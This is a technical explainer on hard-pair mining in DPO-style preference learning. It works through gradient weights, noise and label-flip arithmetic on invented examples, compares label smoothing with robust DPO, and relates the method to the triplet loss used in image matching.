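# Hard-pair mining in preference learning: training on the hardest preferred and hardest rejected responses

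## What makes a preference pair hard

Preference learning methods train a language model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, one labelled preferred and the other rejected. The label may come from a person who read both responses or from a program that scored them. Developers usually apply this training once a model already writes fluently and follows instructions, to make its answers more helpful or less harmful.

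When a prompt has several preferred and several rejected responses, hard-pair mining pairs the preferred response that the current model scores lowest with the rejected response it scores highest. This concentrates training on comparisons that the model still gets wrong or only narrowly gets right. The risk is that some of these comparisons appear wrong only because they are mislabeled. Image recognition researchers used the same idea well before anyone applied it to language models.

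### From comparisons to a loss

Most preference learning rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that is closely related to chess ratings. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a judge preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

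The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Scores of 102 and 101 therefore give the same probability as scores of 2 and 1.

Nobody observes these scores, so developers estimate them with a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard loss for training one, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one:

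$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the network scores the preferred response 2 and the rejected one 1. The loss is 0.31. If the labeller had chosen the other response, the same scores would give a loss of 1.31, and training would make a much larger update, pushing the scores towards the opposite order.

In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the finished reward model grades fresh responses from the language model. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then raises the average grade, while a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the model close to a frozen starting copy, the reference model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues began from the known solution to the penalised problem: the best model $\pi$ takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies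 it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

The rescaling constant $Z(x)$ is very expensive to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone and so cancels whenever one response's score is subtracted from another's. The part that remains is the implicit reward, written here as $u_\theta$ for a model with parameters $\theta$. Putting it into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

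$$u_\theta(y \mid x) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(u_\theta(y_w \mid x) - u_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

The difference inside the brackets is the model margin. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training has made the preferred response four times as probable as under the reference model and the rejected response half as probable. The implicit rewards are then 0.139 and −0.069, so the margin is 0.208 and the loss is 0.595. Before training, the margin was zero and the loss was 0.693, so the model has moved slightly in the right direction.

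### The hardest pair in a group

Datasets often hold more than two responses per prompt. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *GroupDPO*, describe two common ways of sorting them. A reward model can score a batch of candidates, with the top few forming the preferred set and the bottom few the rejected set; or, for mathematics problems, a program can check each final answer and divide the responses into correct and incorrect. Standard DPO then needs one response from each set. Call the preferred set $P$ and the rejected set $N$. Hard-pair mining selects

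$$y^{+} = \arg\min_{y \in P} u_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad y^{-} = \arg\max_{y \in N} u_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The hardest positive, $y^{+}$, and the hardest negative, $y^{-}$, form the pair with the smallest model margin in the group. With eight responses on each side, there are 64 possible pairs, and the rule selects one. Since $u_\theta$ changes as the model trains, the hardest pair changes too, so applying the rule strictly means rescoring the whole group at every step.

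Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* that the implicit reward is zero for every response while the model is still identical to its reference. All pairs therefore tie at the start of training, and the rule cannot choose between them. Huang and colleagues avoided this by scoring each response with its log-probability per token, the score used in SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model.

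The terms "positive" and "negative" come from image matching. *In Defense of the Triplet Loss for Person Re-Identification* (Hermans, Beyer and Leibe, 2017) trains networks to recognise the same pedestrian in different photographs. Each comparison has an anchor image $a$, a positive $p$ showing the same person, and a negative $n$ showing someone else. The network maps images to points, and training pulls $p$ towards $a$ and pushes $n$ away. The hardest positive is the image of the same person farthest from the anchor, such as one in a completely different pose. The hardest negative is the nearest image of another person, perhaps a stranger in similar clothes. *FaceNet* (2015), an earlier face recognition system, defines both the same way.

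In preference learning, the prompt is the anchor, the fixed item against which the model scores every candidate, and a high score corresponds to a short distance. Lan, Niu and colleagues (2025) make this link formally in *LLaVE*, a paper on search across images and text. They write the Bradley-Terry loss for one query and two targets, then extend it to one preferred target against many others. The result is the standard loss of contrastive learning, which trains a model by pulling matching items together and pushing the rest apart. The analogy is looser for labels, because whether two photographs show the same person is a matter of fact, whereas a rejected response may be only slightly worse than the preferred one, or worse in one judge's opinion.

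### Four meanings of "hard"

Studies of preference data use "hard" for at least four different properties, and a result about one may not apply to the others. A small group of responses to the prompt "How many days are there in a leap year?", with invented scores, illustrates the differences.

| Response | Label | Implicit reward | Outside judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "A leap year has 366 days." | preferred | 1.2 | 7 |
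| B. "366, because a leap year adds 29 February to the usual 365 days." | preferred | 0.3 | 9 |
| C. "A leap year has 365 days." | rejected | −0.9 | 1 |
| D. "It depends on the calendar, but usually 366." | rejected | 0.5 | 5 |

These four responses make four possible pairs:

| Pair | Model margin | Reward gap | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against C | 2.1 | 6 | one digit apart |
| A against D | 0.7 | 2 | little overlap |
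| B against C | 1.2 | 8 | some overlap |
| B against D | −0.2 | 4 | little overlap |

The hardest pair by model margin is B against D, the only one that the model ranks the wrong way round. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) use this meaning of hardness in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. They compute the margin of every pair in a dataset and train on the pairs with the lowest margins. Two details matter for comparing their method with mining: they score each pair only once, in advance, and they use a model that has already been through preference training, which is typically not the model they go on to train. The selected pairs are therefore hard for the selecting model, and only presumably for the other one.

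The sign of the margin also matters. Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the signed margin, so a badly misranked pair counts as very hard. Huang and colleagues use its absolute value, so the same pair counts as clear-cut. They give a real example in which a reward model scored the "preferred" response 6.2 points above the other, while the language model scored it 5.5 points below. The reward model was wrong, because the other response had the correct answer. Signed ranking would place this mislabelled pair among the hardest, while ranking by absolute value would place it among the easiest.

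Difficulty can also be measured by the loss, which under DPO is high when the signed margin is low or negative. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) identifies difficult examples by high validation loss and reports that training on overly difficult ones lowered win rates by 9.4%. Yet Qi and colleagues report gains from selecting pairs with small margins, so studies that define "hard" in the same way have reached opposite conclusions.

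A against D has the smallest reward gap. This gap measures hardness by an outside judge's scores, independently of the model in training. *HPS* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure, treating rejected responses as hard when their reward is close to that of the preferred one. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) found only a weak correlation between reward gap and model margin on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Pairs with a large positive model margin had reward gaps of every size, including strongly negative ones. Margins computed with two models from the same family, one with about a billion parameters and one with three billion, did correlate strongly, which lends some support to scoring pairs with a stand-in model, at least within a family.

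By similarity, the hardest pair is A and C, which differ in a single digit. For the model in the example, this pair is the easiest, with a margin of 2.1, because the model has learned the fact, despite the shared wording. Lan and colleagues use similarity to define hard negatives as the five wrong targets whose embeddings (the lists of numbers by which a network represents its inputs) lie closest to the query's. In their setting, and in image matching, the distance between embeddings is the model's score, so similarity and model margin are equivalent. A language model scores a response by its probability, so the two can differ. Much of the confusion over "hard negatives" probably comes from applying the term to language models without noticing this difference. Zou and colleagues notice it and choose the reward gap, partly because they consider good sentence embeddings impractical to obtain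 in this kind of training.

Prompt difficulty differs from pair difficulty because it is a property of the whole group of responses to a prompt. In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) sample ten responses to each prompt from the model, score them with a reward model, and call the prompt difficult if the mean score is low. The mean is the same for every pair in the group, so it can't be used to choose among them. When they trained one 8-billion-parameter model on the most difficult quarter of their prompts, it reached a length-adjusted win rate of 24.2% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of 805 questions. Training on equal numbers of easier prompts gave 29.5% on average. With a stronger model of the same size, the difference almost vanished (34.3% against 34.8%). These results are weak evidence about hard pairs, because they paired the best of five responses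 with the worst for every prompt.

### The opposite convention

Developers usually sample several responses, score them with a reward model, and train on the highest-scoring response against the lowest. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) treats this max-min rule as the conventional strategy and tests alternatives. In the leap-year group, the rule selects B against C, with a reward gap of 8 and a comfortable model margin of 1.2. This is the opposite of choosing the smallest reward gap, and it is attractive because the label is less likely to be backwards when the gap is wide.

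A max-min pair is usually easy, but not always. The max-min rule doesn't use the score of the model being trained, and given the weak correlation that Deng and colleagues found, some of the pairs it selects will have small or negative model margins. The wide gap may also depend on the choice of reward model. When Deng and colleagues rescored max-min pairs with a second reward model that had similar benchmark results, the preference became ambiguous for some of them.

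### Speed, variance and error

The main argument for mining hard pairs is that it speeds up training. Rafailov and colleagues show that the DPO gradient already gives more weight to pairs the model ranks more wrongly, so a hard pair should move the parameters further than an easy one, though that movement may not help on other prompts. Huang and colleagues prove a speed-up for an idealised case in which the learner adjusts a separate number for each response and knows the true rewards. Always choosing the pair whose model margin is furthest from its true reward gap took less than half as many steps as choosing pairs at random. The proof does not cover hard-pair mining, which selects pairs by the model margin alone.

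Gradient variance is how much the direction and size of the update differ between random draws of training data at the same model parameters. Mining could raise it, because keeping one extreme pair from each group makes the update depend on two unusual responses and loses the averaging that the other pairs would have supplied. Mining could also lower it, because the choice of pair involves no chance once the group is fixed, whereas a randomly drawn pair differs from draw to draw. Determining the net effect requires measuring the variance at fixed parameters. A jagged loss curve is not enough, because the parameters change throughout training.

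The oldest worry about hard examples is that they may be errors. Hermans and colleagues warn that training on only the hardest examples would select outliers far too often, and *FaceNet* warns that searching a whole dataset for the hardest cases would likely yield mislabelled and badly photographed faces. Preference data has the same weakness. Response D, the hardest negative in the leap-year group, is arguably right, because a leap year in the Hebrew calendar has 383 days or more. If so, D is a false negative, an acceptable response treated as a bad one, and mining would train the model against it. The harm depends on the rate of wrong labels among the hardest pairs, which may be far higher than in the dataset as a whole.

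## How the hardest pair changes the gradient: a worked example

Each training update moves the model's parameters a small step against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. For one preference pair under DPO, the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the model margin. The slope of $\log\sigma(m)$ is $1-\sigma(m)$, which equals $\sigma(-m)$. The parameters enter $m$ only through the trained model's two log-probabilities, because the reference model is frozen. The chain rule then gives the update direction for the pair:

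$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The bracketed term raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the pair's gradient weight and also the probability, under the Bradley-Terry model and the current scores, that a judge would choose the rejected response. A pair the model ranks correctly by a margin of 3 has a weight of 0.05, a tied pair has 0.5, and a pair it ranks wrongly by 3 has 0.95. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version of the method without this weight can cause the language model to degenerate.

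DPO is therefore already a mild form of hard-pair mining. Strict mining goes further and uses only the hardest pair for the update.

### Sixteen pairs from eight responses

Suppose a model partway through training gives a prompt's four preferred responses implicit rewards of 2.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5, and its four rejected responses implicit rewards of 0.8, 0.1, −0.9 and −1.6. These numbers are invented. Each cell below gives the gradient weight of one pair, with its margin in brackets.

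| Preferred score | Rejected 0.8 | Rejected 0.1 | Rejected −0.9 | Rejected −1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.23 (1.2) | 0.13 (1.9) | 0.05 (2.9) | 0.03 (3.6) |
| 1.2 | 0.40 (0.4) | 0.25 (1.1) | 0.11 (2.1) | 0.06 (2.8) |
| 0.4 | 0.60 (−0.4) | 0.43 (0.3) | 0.21 (1.3) | 0.12 (2.0) |
| −0.5 | 0.79 (−1.3) | 0.65 (−0.6) | 0.40 (0.4) | 0.25 (1.1) |

The model ranks three of the sixteen pairs wrongly. The hardest pair, in the bottom left corner, has a weight of 0.79, about thirty times that of the easiest pair, in the top right. The mean weight is 0.29. If a developer trained on all sixteen pairs, the hardest would contribute about 17% of the total weight. With mining, the developer trains only on the hardest pair, so that pair contributes all the weight, and the update is 2.7 times as strong as the average pair's.

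The hinge loss is an intermediate option. It comes from support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, and its simplest form is $\max(0, 1-m)$. Its gradient weight is 1 for every pair with a margin below 1 and zero for every other pair. In this group it keeps six pairs and drops ten, and it gives a pair with a margin of 0.4 the same weight as one with a margin of −1.3. The same six pairs carry 69% of the weight under the logistic loss, so the two losses differ less than you might expect from their formulas.

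*SLiC-HF* (2023) trained language models with a hinge-type loss on the difference between two log-probabilities. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) applied the hinge to probabilities measured against the reference model, which makes it a direct variant of DPO. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, put both losses into one family of functions of the margin. The hinge loss stops pushing once the margin is wide enough, but they point out that the logistic loss keeps pushing the margins towards infinity when the preferred and rejected responses are fully separable, because its weight never quite reaches zero.

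Experiments suggest that the choice between such losses makes little difference. On a summarisation task, Tang and colleagues found that different members of the family performed similarly once $\beta$ was tuned. Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*, describe the hinge as a kind of hard-example mining and test it on a model with half a billion parameters. The hinge version of DPO won 34.60% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, against 34.41% for ordinary DPO, a difference well within the standard deviation of about 1.7 points. Their results with a related hinge loss, which tests each response's score separately, suggest one reason. At $\beta = 0.1$ the scores rarely passed the cut-off, so the hinge dropped almost nothing, while at $\beta \geq 1$ it dropped so much after a few updates that learning stalled.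 A fixed cut-off works only if the scores fall on both sides of it. Mining needs no cut-off, because a group always has a hardest pair, even when the model ranks every pair correctly.

### Signal and noise

A stronger update isn't necessarily a better one. To compare the two, assume that every pair in the example teaches the same lesson. Its bracket contains a shared vector $d$, the direction that would improve the model in general, plus noise from the peculiarities of the two responses:

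$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) = d + \xi_w - \xi_l$$

Each noise vector $\xi$ has mean zero and total variance $s^2$, and is independent of the others and of the scores. Real responses will break these assumptions, some of them badly, but the simple version separates effects that are easy to confuse. The constant $\beta$ multiplies everything equally, so we can leave it out.

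A chosen pair with weight $w$ contributes the update $w(d + \xi_w - \xi_l)$, which has signal $wd$ and noise variance $2w^2s^2$. The hardest pair has weight 0.786, so its noise variance is $2 \times 0.786^2 = 1.24$ in units of $s^2$. A pair drawn at random has an expected signal of 0.29 and a noise variance of 0.27, which is twice the mean squared weight. Mining therefore raises the noise variance more than fourfold.

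Training on all sixteen pairs averages the noise away, though less than sixteenfold, because the pairs share responses. The noise of each preferred response enters the update through its four pairs together, so its coefficient is the sum of its row in the table divided by 16. Rejected responses work the same way with columns:

$$\frac{\text{noise variance}}{s^2} = \sum_{i=1}^{4}\Big(\frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{4} w_{ij}\Big)^2 + \sum_{j=1}^{4}\Big(\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{4} w_{ij}\Big)^2 = 0.0275 + 0.0273 = 0.055$$

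The squared signal divided by the noise variance is a useful summary. The table gives this ratio for $|d| = s$; a weaker signal would lower every ratio by the same factor. The table also lists the number of backward passes, which compute how each parameter affects a response's probability. One pair needs two backward passes, and all sixteen pairs need only eight, one per response.

| Training data for one update | Signal | Noise variance | Squared signal over noise | Backward passes |
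|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest pair, one prompt | 0.79 | 1.24 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Random pair, one prompt | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 2 |
| All 16 pairs, one prompt | 0.29 | 0.055 | 1.57 | 8 |
| Random pair from each of four prompts | 0.29 | 0.068 | 1.27 | 8 |
| Hardest pair from each of four prompts | 0.79 | 0.31 | 2.00 | 8 |

The last row assumes four prompts with the same scores and independent noise. For the same eight backward passes, its update has more than five times the noise variance of the all-pairs update, but about seven times the squared signal. Gradient variance alone is therefore a poor guide to the quality of an update, because anything that enlarges the gradient also enlarges its variance.

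The easiest pairs would give the same improvement in the ratio, because a single chosen pair's weight multiplies signal and noise alike and cancels out. The easiest pair, with its weight of 0.03, also scores 0.50, and the easiest pairs from four prompts would also score 2.00. They would produce much smaller steps at the same learning rate, but a developer could raise it. Adam, the optimizer most language model developers use, does much of this automatically by dividing each update by a running measure of recent gradient size.

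Updates with more even weights score higher in the table. A random pair does worse because its weight varies from draw to draw, which lowers the expected signal relative to the typical noise. The random draw also adds variance along $d$, which the table omits; including it would reduce 0.32 to about 0.27. The all-pairs update falls short of 2.00 because its weights are uneven, with the preferred response at −0.5 carrying 44% of the weight on the preferred side. Eight responses with equal weights would reach 2.00 within a single prompt.

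Using four prompts has a further advantage over using one. All pairs from the same prompt share some noise, which averaging within the group can't remove. Adding a prompt-level noise term of variance $s^2$ to $d$ lowers the four-prompt mining figure to 1.33 and the all-pairs figure to 0.61. But this advantage comes from the variety of prompts, so random pairs from four prompts have it too.

Mining has an advantage of its own only if hard pairs have a larger or more useful $d$ than easy ones. This is plausible, because the model may have little left to learn from a pair it already ranks well, whatever the pair's gradient direction, while a misranked pair may reveal a mistake the model also makes on other prompts. The example gives every pair the same $d$, so the real difference can only be measured by experiment.

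### The cost of finding the pair

In addition to the backward passes, finding the hardest pair requires forward passes (runs through the model that yield a probability without computing gradients). The developer must first score all eight responses with the current model, which takes eight forward passes, and then subtract to get the sixteen margins. The reference model never changes, so its scores require no further computation if the developer computed and stored them before training.

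For four prompts, mining takes 32 forward passes to score the candidates, then eight forward and eight backward passes to train on the selected responses. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the total is about 56 forward-pass equivalents. Training on random pairs from four prompts takes 24, as does the all-pairs update on one prompt. Leng and colleagues use a memory-saving method for group losses that adds a scoring pass over every response, which would bring the all-pairs figure to 32.

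On an equal budget of 56, the ranking reverses. Mining still reaches 2.00, while random pairs could cover more than nine prompts and reach about 3.0. All-pairs updates could reach about 2.7 with the extra scoring pass or 3.7 without it. Under these assumptions, mining is worthwhile only when scoring takes almost no extra compute. This can happen if the model has just generated the responses itself and stored their probabilities. A developer can also reuse old scores for many updates, but then the chosen pair may no longer be the hardest.

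### A different objective

A random pair gives, on average, the same update as all sixteen pairs together. The hardest pair doesn't. The logistic loss falls as the margin rises, so the pair with the smallest margin always has the largest loss, and mining minimises the maximum of the sixteen losses instead of their mean:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hard}} = \max_{i,j}\,\big[-\log\sigma(m_{ij})\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i,j}\big[-\log\sigma(m_{ij})\big]$$

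In the example, the largest loss is 1.54 and the mean is 0.42. Suppose an update changes the preferred scores from 2.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5 to 1.5, 0.7, −0.1 and −0.2 and leaves the rejected scores unchanged. The largest loss falls to 1.31, so the model has improved by the mining objective. But the mean loss rises to 0.48, because three of the four preferred scores fell.

The maximum is a sensible objective if a single bad answer outranking a good one is a serious failure, while the mean fits better if the aim is to win most comparisons. Neither guarantees better text. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) warns that, in personalised writing, training on poorly chosen pairs may improve a DPO-style objective while making the output worse. The maximum is also fragile because one odd response can determine it. Image-matching researchers have seen training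 on the hardest examples collapse.

### When some labels are wrong

Now suppose that 10% of pair labels are flipped at random and that the model's scores are calibrated, meaning that when they imply an 80% chance that one response in a pair is truly preferred, it is truly preferred 80% of the time. How likely is the hardest pair to have the wrong label?

The label says that response A beats response B, but the model's margin for A over B is −1.3. Before anyone looks at the label, the chance that A is truly better is $\sigma(-1.3) = 0.214$, and the chance that B is better is 0.786. There are two ways to end up with a label in favour of A:

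- A is better and the label is right, with probability $0.214 \times 0.9 = 0.193$.
- B is better and the label is flipped, with probability $0.786 \times 0.1 = 0.079$.

The label is wrong in 0.079 out of 0.271 cases, or 29%. In general, for a flip rate $\varepsilon$, Bayes' rule gives

$$q(m) = P(\text{label wrong} \mid m) = \frac{\varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)}{\varepsilon\,\sigma(-m) + (1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)}, \qquad \frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,e^{-m}$$

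The second form shows that each one-unit drop in the margin multiplies the odds of a wrong label by 2.7. The easiest pair, with a margin of 3.6, has a 0.3% chance of being mislabeled. For a pair drawn at random from the group, the chance is 6.3%, which is below the overall 10% because the model agrees with most of the labels here. The pair selected by mining has by far the highest risk of a wrong label.

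A wrong label reverses the update, which then moves along $-d$. If the label is wrong with probability $q$, this multiplies the pair's expected signal by $1-2q$. For the hardest pair this factor is 0.42, so the squared signal falls to 18% of its clean value. The comparison for eight backward passes changes as follows.

| Training data for one update | Correct labels | 10% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
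| Hardest pair from each of four prompts | 2.00 | 0.35 |
| Random pair from each of four prompts | 1.27 | 0.75 |
| All 16 pairs, one prompt | 1.57 | 0.93 |

Mining goes from first place to last. These figures slightly overstate how well every method does, because the chance reversals also add variance that the table leaves out. In this group, the all-pairs update overtakes mining at an error rate between 2% and 3%, and few preference datasets are likely to have a lower one. *ROPO* (2024) cites earlier studies that found noise of 20–40% in preference data from both human and machine labellers. At a flip rate of 20%, the hardest pair in the example has a 48% chance of being mislabelled. At 21.4%, the chance reaches one half and the expected signal is zero. At 30%, the chance is 61%, and training on the pair does more harm than good on average.

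Two of the assumptions may not hold. The model may not be calibrated, especially early in training. When all margins are still close to zero, they provide no information about the labels, so every pair has the same 10% risk of being mislabelled. If the model is overconfident, that risk is lower on a badly misranked pair than the formula gives, because more of those pairs reflect the model's own mistakes. The pairs may also not have been labelled separately. When a reward model or an answer checker sorts whole responses into preferred and rejected sets, one misfiled response corrupts all four of its pairs, which would make the all-pairs figure worse than it is here.

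A uniform flip rate is also doubtful. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue that the chance of an annotation error depends on what the annotator is reading. Long responses, for example, take annotators more effort to judge. They estimate a separate flip probability for each pair from the responses' lengths, their probabilities under the model, and their implicit rewards. If errors cluster in certain kinds of pairs and the model has learned the correct ranking from other pairs, the mislabelled pairs will tend to have negative margins, and mining will select them.

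Changing the loss doesn't avoid the problem. The hinge loss gives a mislabelled pair with a negative margin its full weight of 1. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li) describes how generalization decays as label noise grows, for hinge and squared losses as well as the logistic loss.

### Label smoothing and robust DPO

The standard reply to noisy labels is to train as if each label were only probably right. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, credit the DPO version of this idea, label smoothing, to Mitchell (2023). Its loss mixes the ordinary loss with a little of the loss for the opposite label:

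$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

The first term has weight $(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(-m)$ and the second acts in the opposite direction with weight $\varepsilon\,\sigma(m)$, so the net weight is $\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the hardest pair's weight falls from 0.79 to 0.69. The easiest pair's weight becomes −0.07, so training now narrows its margin. The weight is zero at a margin of about 2.2, where the model's confidence $\sigma(m)$ equals the assumed reliability of the labels, $1-\varepsilon = 0.9$.

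Smoothing protects well against overconfidence but poorly against mining's particular weakness. It subtracts the same amount from every pair's weight, which removes 13% of the hardest pair's weight but 25% of the weight of a pair with a margin of 0.4. The hardest pair therefore counts for more relative to moderately hard pairs than it did without smoothing. Smoothing also leaves the mining rule unchanged, so the developer still trains on the same suspect pair, with a slightly smaller step. The pair's squared signal-to-noise ratio stays the same because the weight cancels.

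Chowdhury and colleagues object to smoothing on other grounds. They show that it is biased: averaged over the random flips, the smoothed loss doesn't equal the loss that clean labels would have given. Their alternative, robust DPO, subtracts the opposite-label loss instead of adding it, and rescales:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

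The weight becomes $\sigma(-m) + \varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. It seems odd to respond to unreliable labels by trusting them more, but the arithmetic works out. Take a pair whose correctly labelled margin is $m$, and write $c$ for the added constant. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the label is right, and the update has weight $\sigma(-m)+c$ in the correct direction. With probability $\varepsilon$ the label is flipped, the margin changes sign, and the update has weight $\sigma(m)+c$ in the wrong direction. The average is

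$$(1-\varepsilon)\big[\sigma(-m)+c\big] - \varepsilon\big[\sigma(m)+c\big] = \sigma(-m) - \varepsilon + c(1-2\varepsilon) = \sigma(-m)$$

which is exactly the weight under clean labels. The price is extra data. Chowdhury and colleagues estimate, for a simplified class of models, that robust DPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many samples as ordinary DPO needs with clean labels, or 1.56 times as many at a 10% flip rate.

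They tested the correction by training GPT-2 Large, an older language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using 10,000 preference pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. After 1,000 steps, robust DPO reached a mean reward of 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO on clean labels. On the noisy labels, ordinary DPO reached 0.88 and label smoothing 0.83. On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, robust DPO improved the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO and 39.2% for smoothing.

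However, the film-review result provides little evidence about mined pairs. Chowdhury and colleagues flipped those labels at random, with the same probability for every pair, and didn't choose pairs by margin. The proof requires both conditions because it averages over all the labels a pair might have received, whereas mining uses the label to determine whether to keep the pair.

Consider many pairs like the hardest one in the example, whose two responses differ by 1.3 in implicit reward. With a calibrated model and 10% flips, the label contradicts the model 27% of the time, and robust DPO then pushes against the model's ranking with a weight of 0.911. The label agrees with the model the other 73% of the time, and robust DPO pushes the other way with a weight of 0.339. The two pushes cancel on average (0.27 × 0.911 and 0.73 × 0.339 are both about 0.25), as they should when the model is already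 right about such pairs. Mining keeps the contradicting cases and usually discards the agreeing ones, so it removes most of the opposing push that the correction depends on. Ordinary DPO with clean labels has a similar problem, because judges under the Bradley-Terry model sometimes prefer the lower-scored response and mining collects those cases too, but robust DPO makes the remaining push stronger.

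### Weighting by the chance of error

For pairs with an observed margin of −1.3, the true labels would have given an average weight of $0.71 \times 0.786 - 0.29 \times 0.214 = 0.50$. The first product covers the correctly labeled pairs. The second covers the pairs with flipped labels, and it is subtracted because their gradient should have pointed the other way. Ordinary DPO, label smoothing and robust DPO all give these pairs a larger weight, and robust DPO gives the largest.

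| Method, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Margin −1.3 | Margin 0.4 | Margin 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Label smoothing | 0.69 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| Robust DPO | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Weight adjusted for each pair's chance of error | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.02 |

Two recent methods use the weight in the last row. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, apply Bayes' rule to every label during training, with a separate reliability for each annotator, and use the resulting probability in place of a fixed smoothing rate. Xu and colleagues maximise the likelihood of the noisy labels directly. With $p = \sigma(m)$, their gradient weight is

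$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p}{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon}\,(1-p)$$

A little algebra shows that the two derivations give the same weight whenever they use the same flip rate. The methods differ in how they estimate that rate. Cao and colleagues report gains of up to 7.0 percentage points in AlpacaEval 2 win rate over the standard versions of the algorithms they modified.

As the margin falls, this weight rises to a peak and then declines, while the DPO weight keeps rising. At a 10% flip rate, the peak is 0.50, at a margin of about −1.1. A pair with a margin of −3 gets a weight of 0.26, compared with 0.95 under DPO, because its label is more likely wrong than right. If labels are noisy, the best pairs to train on are therefore moderately hard, and a rule that always picks the lowest margin will skip them whenever the group contains a harder pair.

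The adjustment relies on the model's current scores, so it can't distinguish a mislabelled pair from a correctly labelled one on which the model is confidently mistaken. If the model has a firm misconception, the adjustment would discount exactly the labels that could correct it. Xu and colleagues use a warm-up phase to fit the flip estimates with what the model has learned early in training, because networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors. That helps if the early patterns are right. But if the misconception is itself a general pattern learned long before preference training, no weighting based on the model's own margins will reveal it, and the developer needs a second label from someone else.

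## The batch-hard triplet loss in image matching

The worked example assumed that the model learns the same thing from every pair, so it could not show whether hard pairs are more useful than easy ones. Image-matching researchers have compared hard and easy examples for over a decade, using labels that are mostly correct. Their results generally favour hard examples, but mining the hardest examples in a whole dataset has sometimes made training fail completely.

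### The triplet loss

The triplet loss compares two distances $D$ between embeddings, from the anchor $a$ to the positive $p$ (the same person) and from the anchor to the negative $n$ (a stranger):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{triplet}} = \max\big(0,\; \alpha + D(a,p) - D(a,n)\big)$$

The constant $\alpha$ is the margin by which the negative must lie farther from the anchor than the positive. Suppose $\alpha = 0.2$ and the positive lies at a distance of 0.6. A negative at 0.7 gives a loss of 0.1, so training pulls the positive closer and pushes the negative away. A negative at 1.1 gives a loss of zero and no gradient.

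This is the hinge loss again, with $\alpha$ as the cut-off. If a shorter distance counts as a higher score, $D(a,n) - D(a,p)$ is the model margin $m$. Hermans and colleagues also tried a "soft margin" version, $\ln(1 + e^{D(a,p) - D(a,n)})$, which equals $-\log\sigma(m)$. It is therefore the DPO loss with distances in place of implicit rewards.

A large dataset contains far more triplets than anyone could train on. MARS, a collection of pedestrian images cut from video, has about 510,000 training images of 625 people, which makes roughly 200 trillion triplets. The network soon learns to separate people in differently coloured clothes, and from then on most random triplets have zero loss but still require a pass through the network. Easy pairs waste compute in much the same way under the logistic loss, because their weights are close to zero.

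### Collapse and the semi-hard rule

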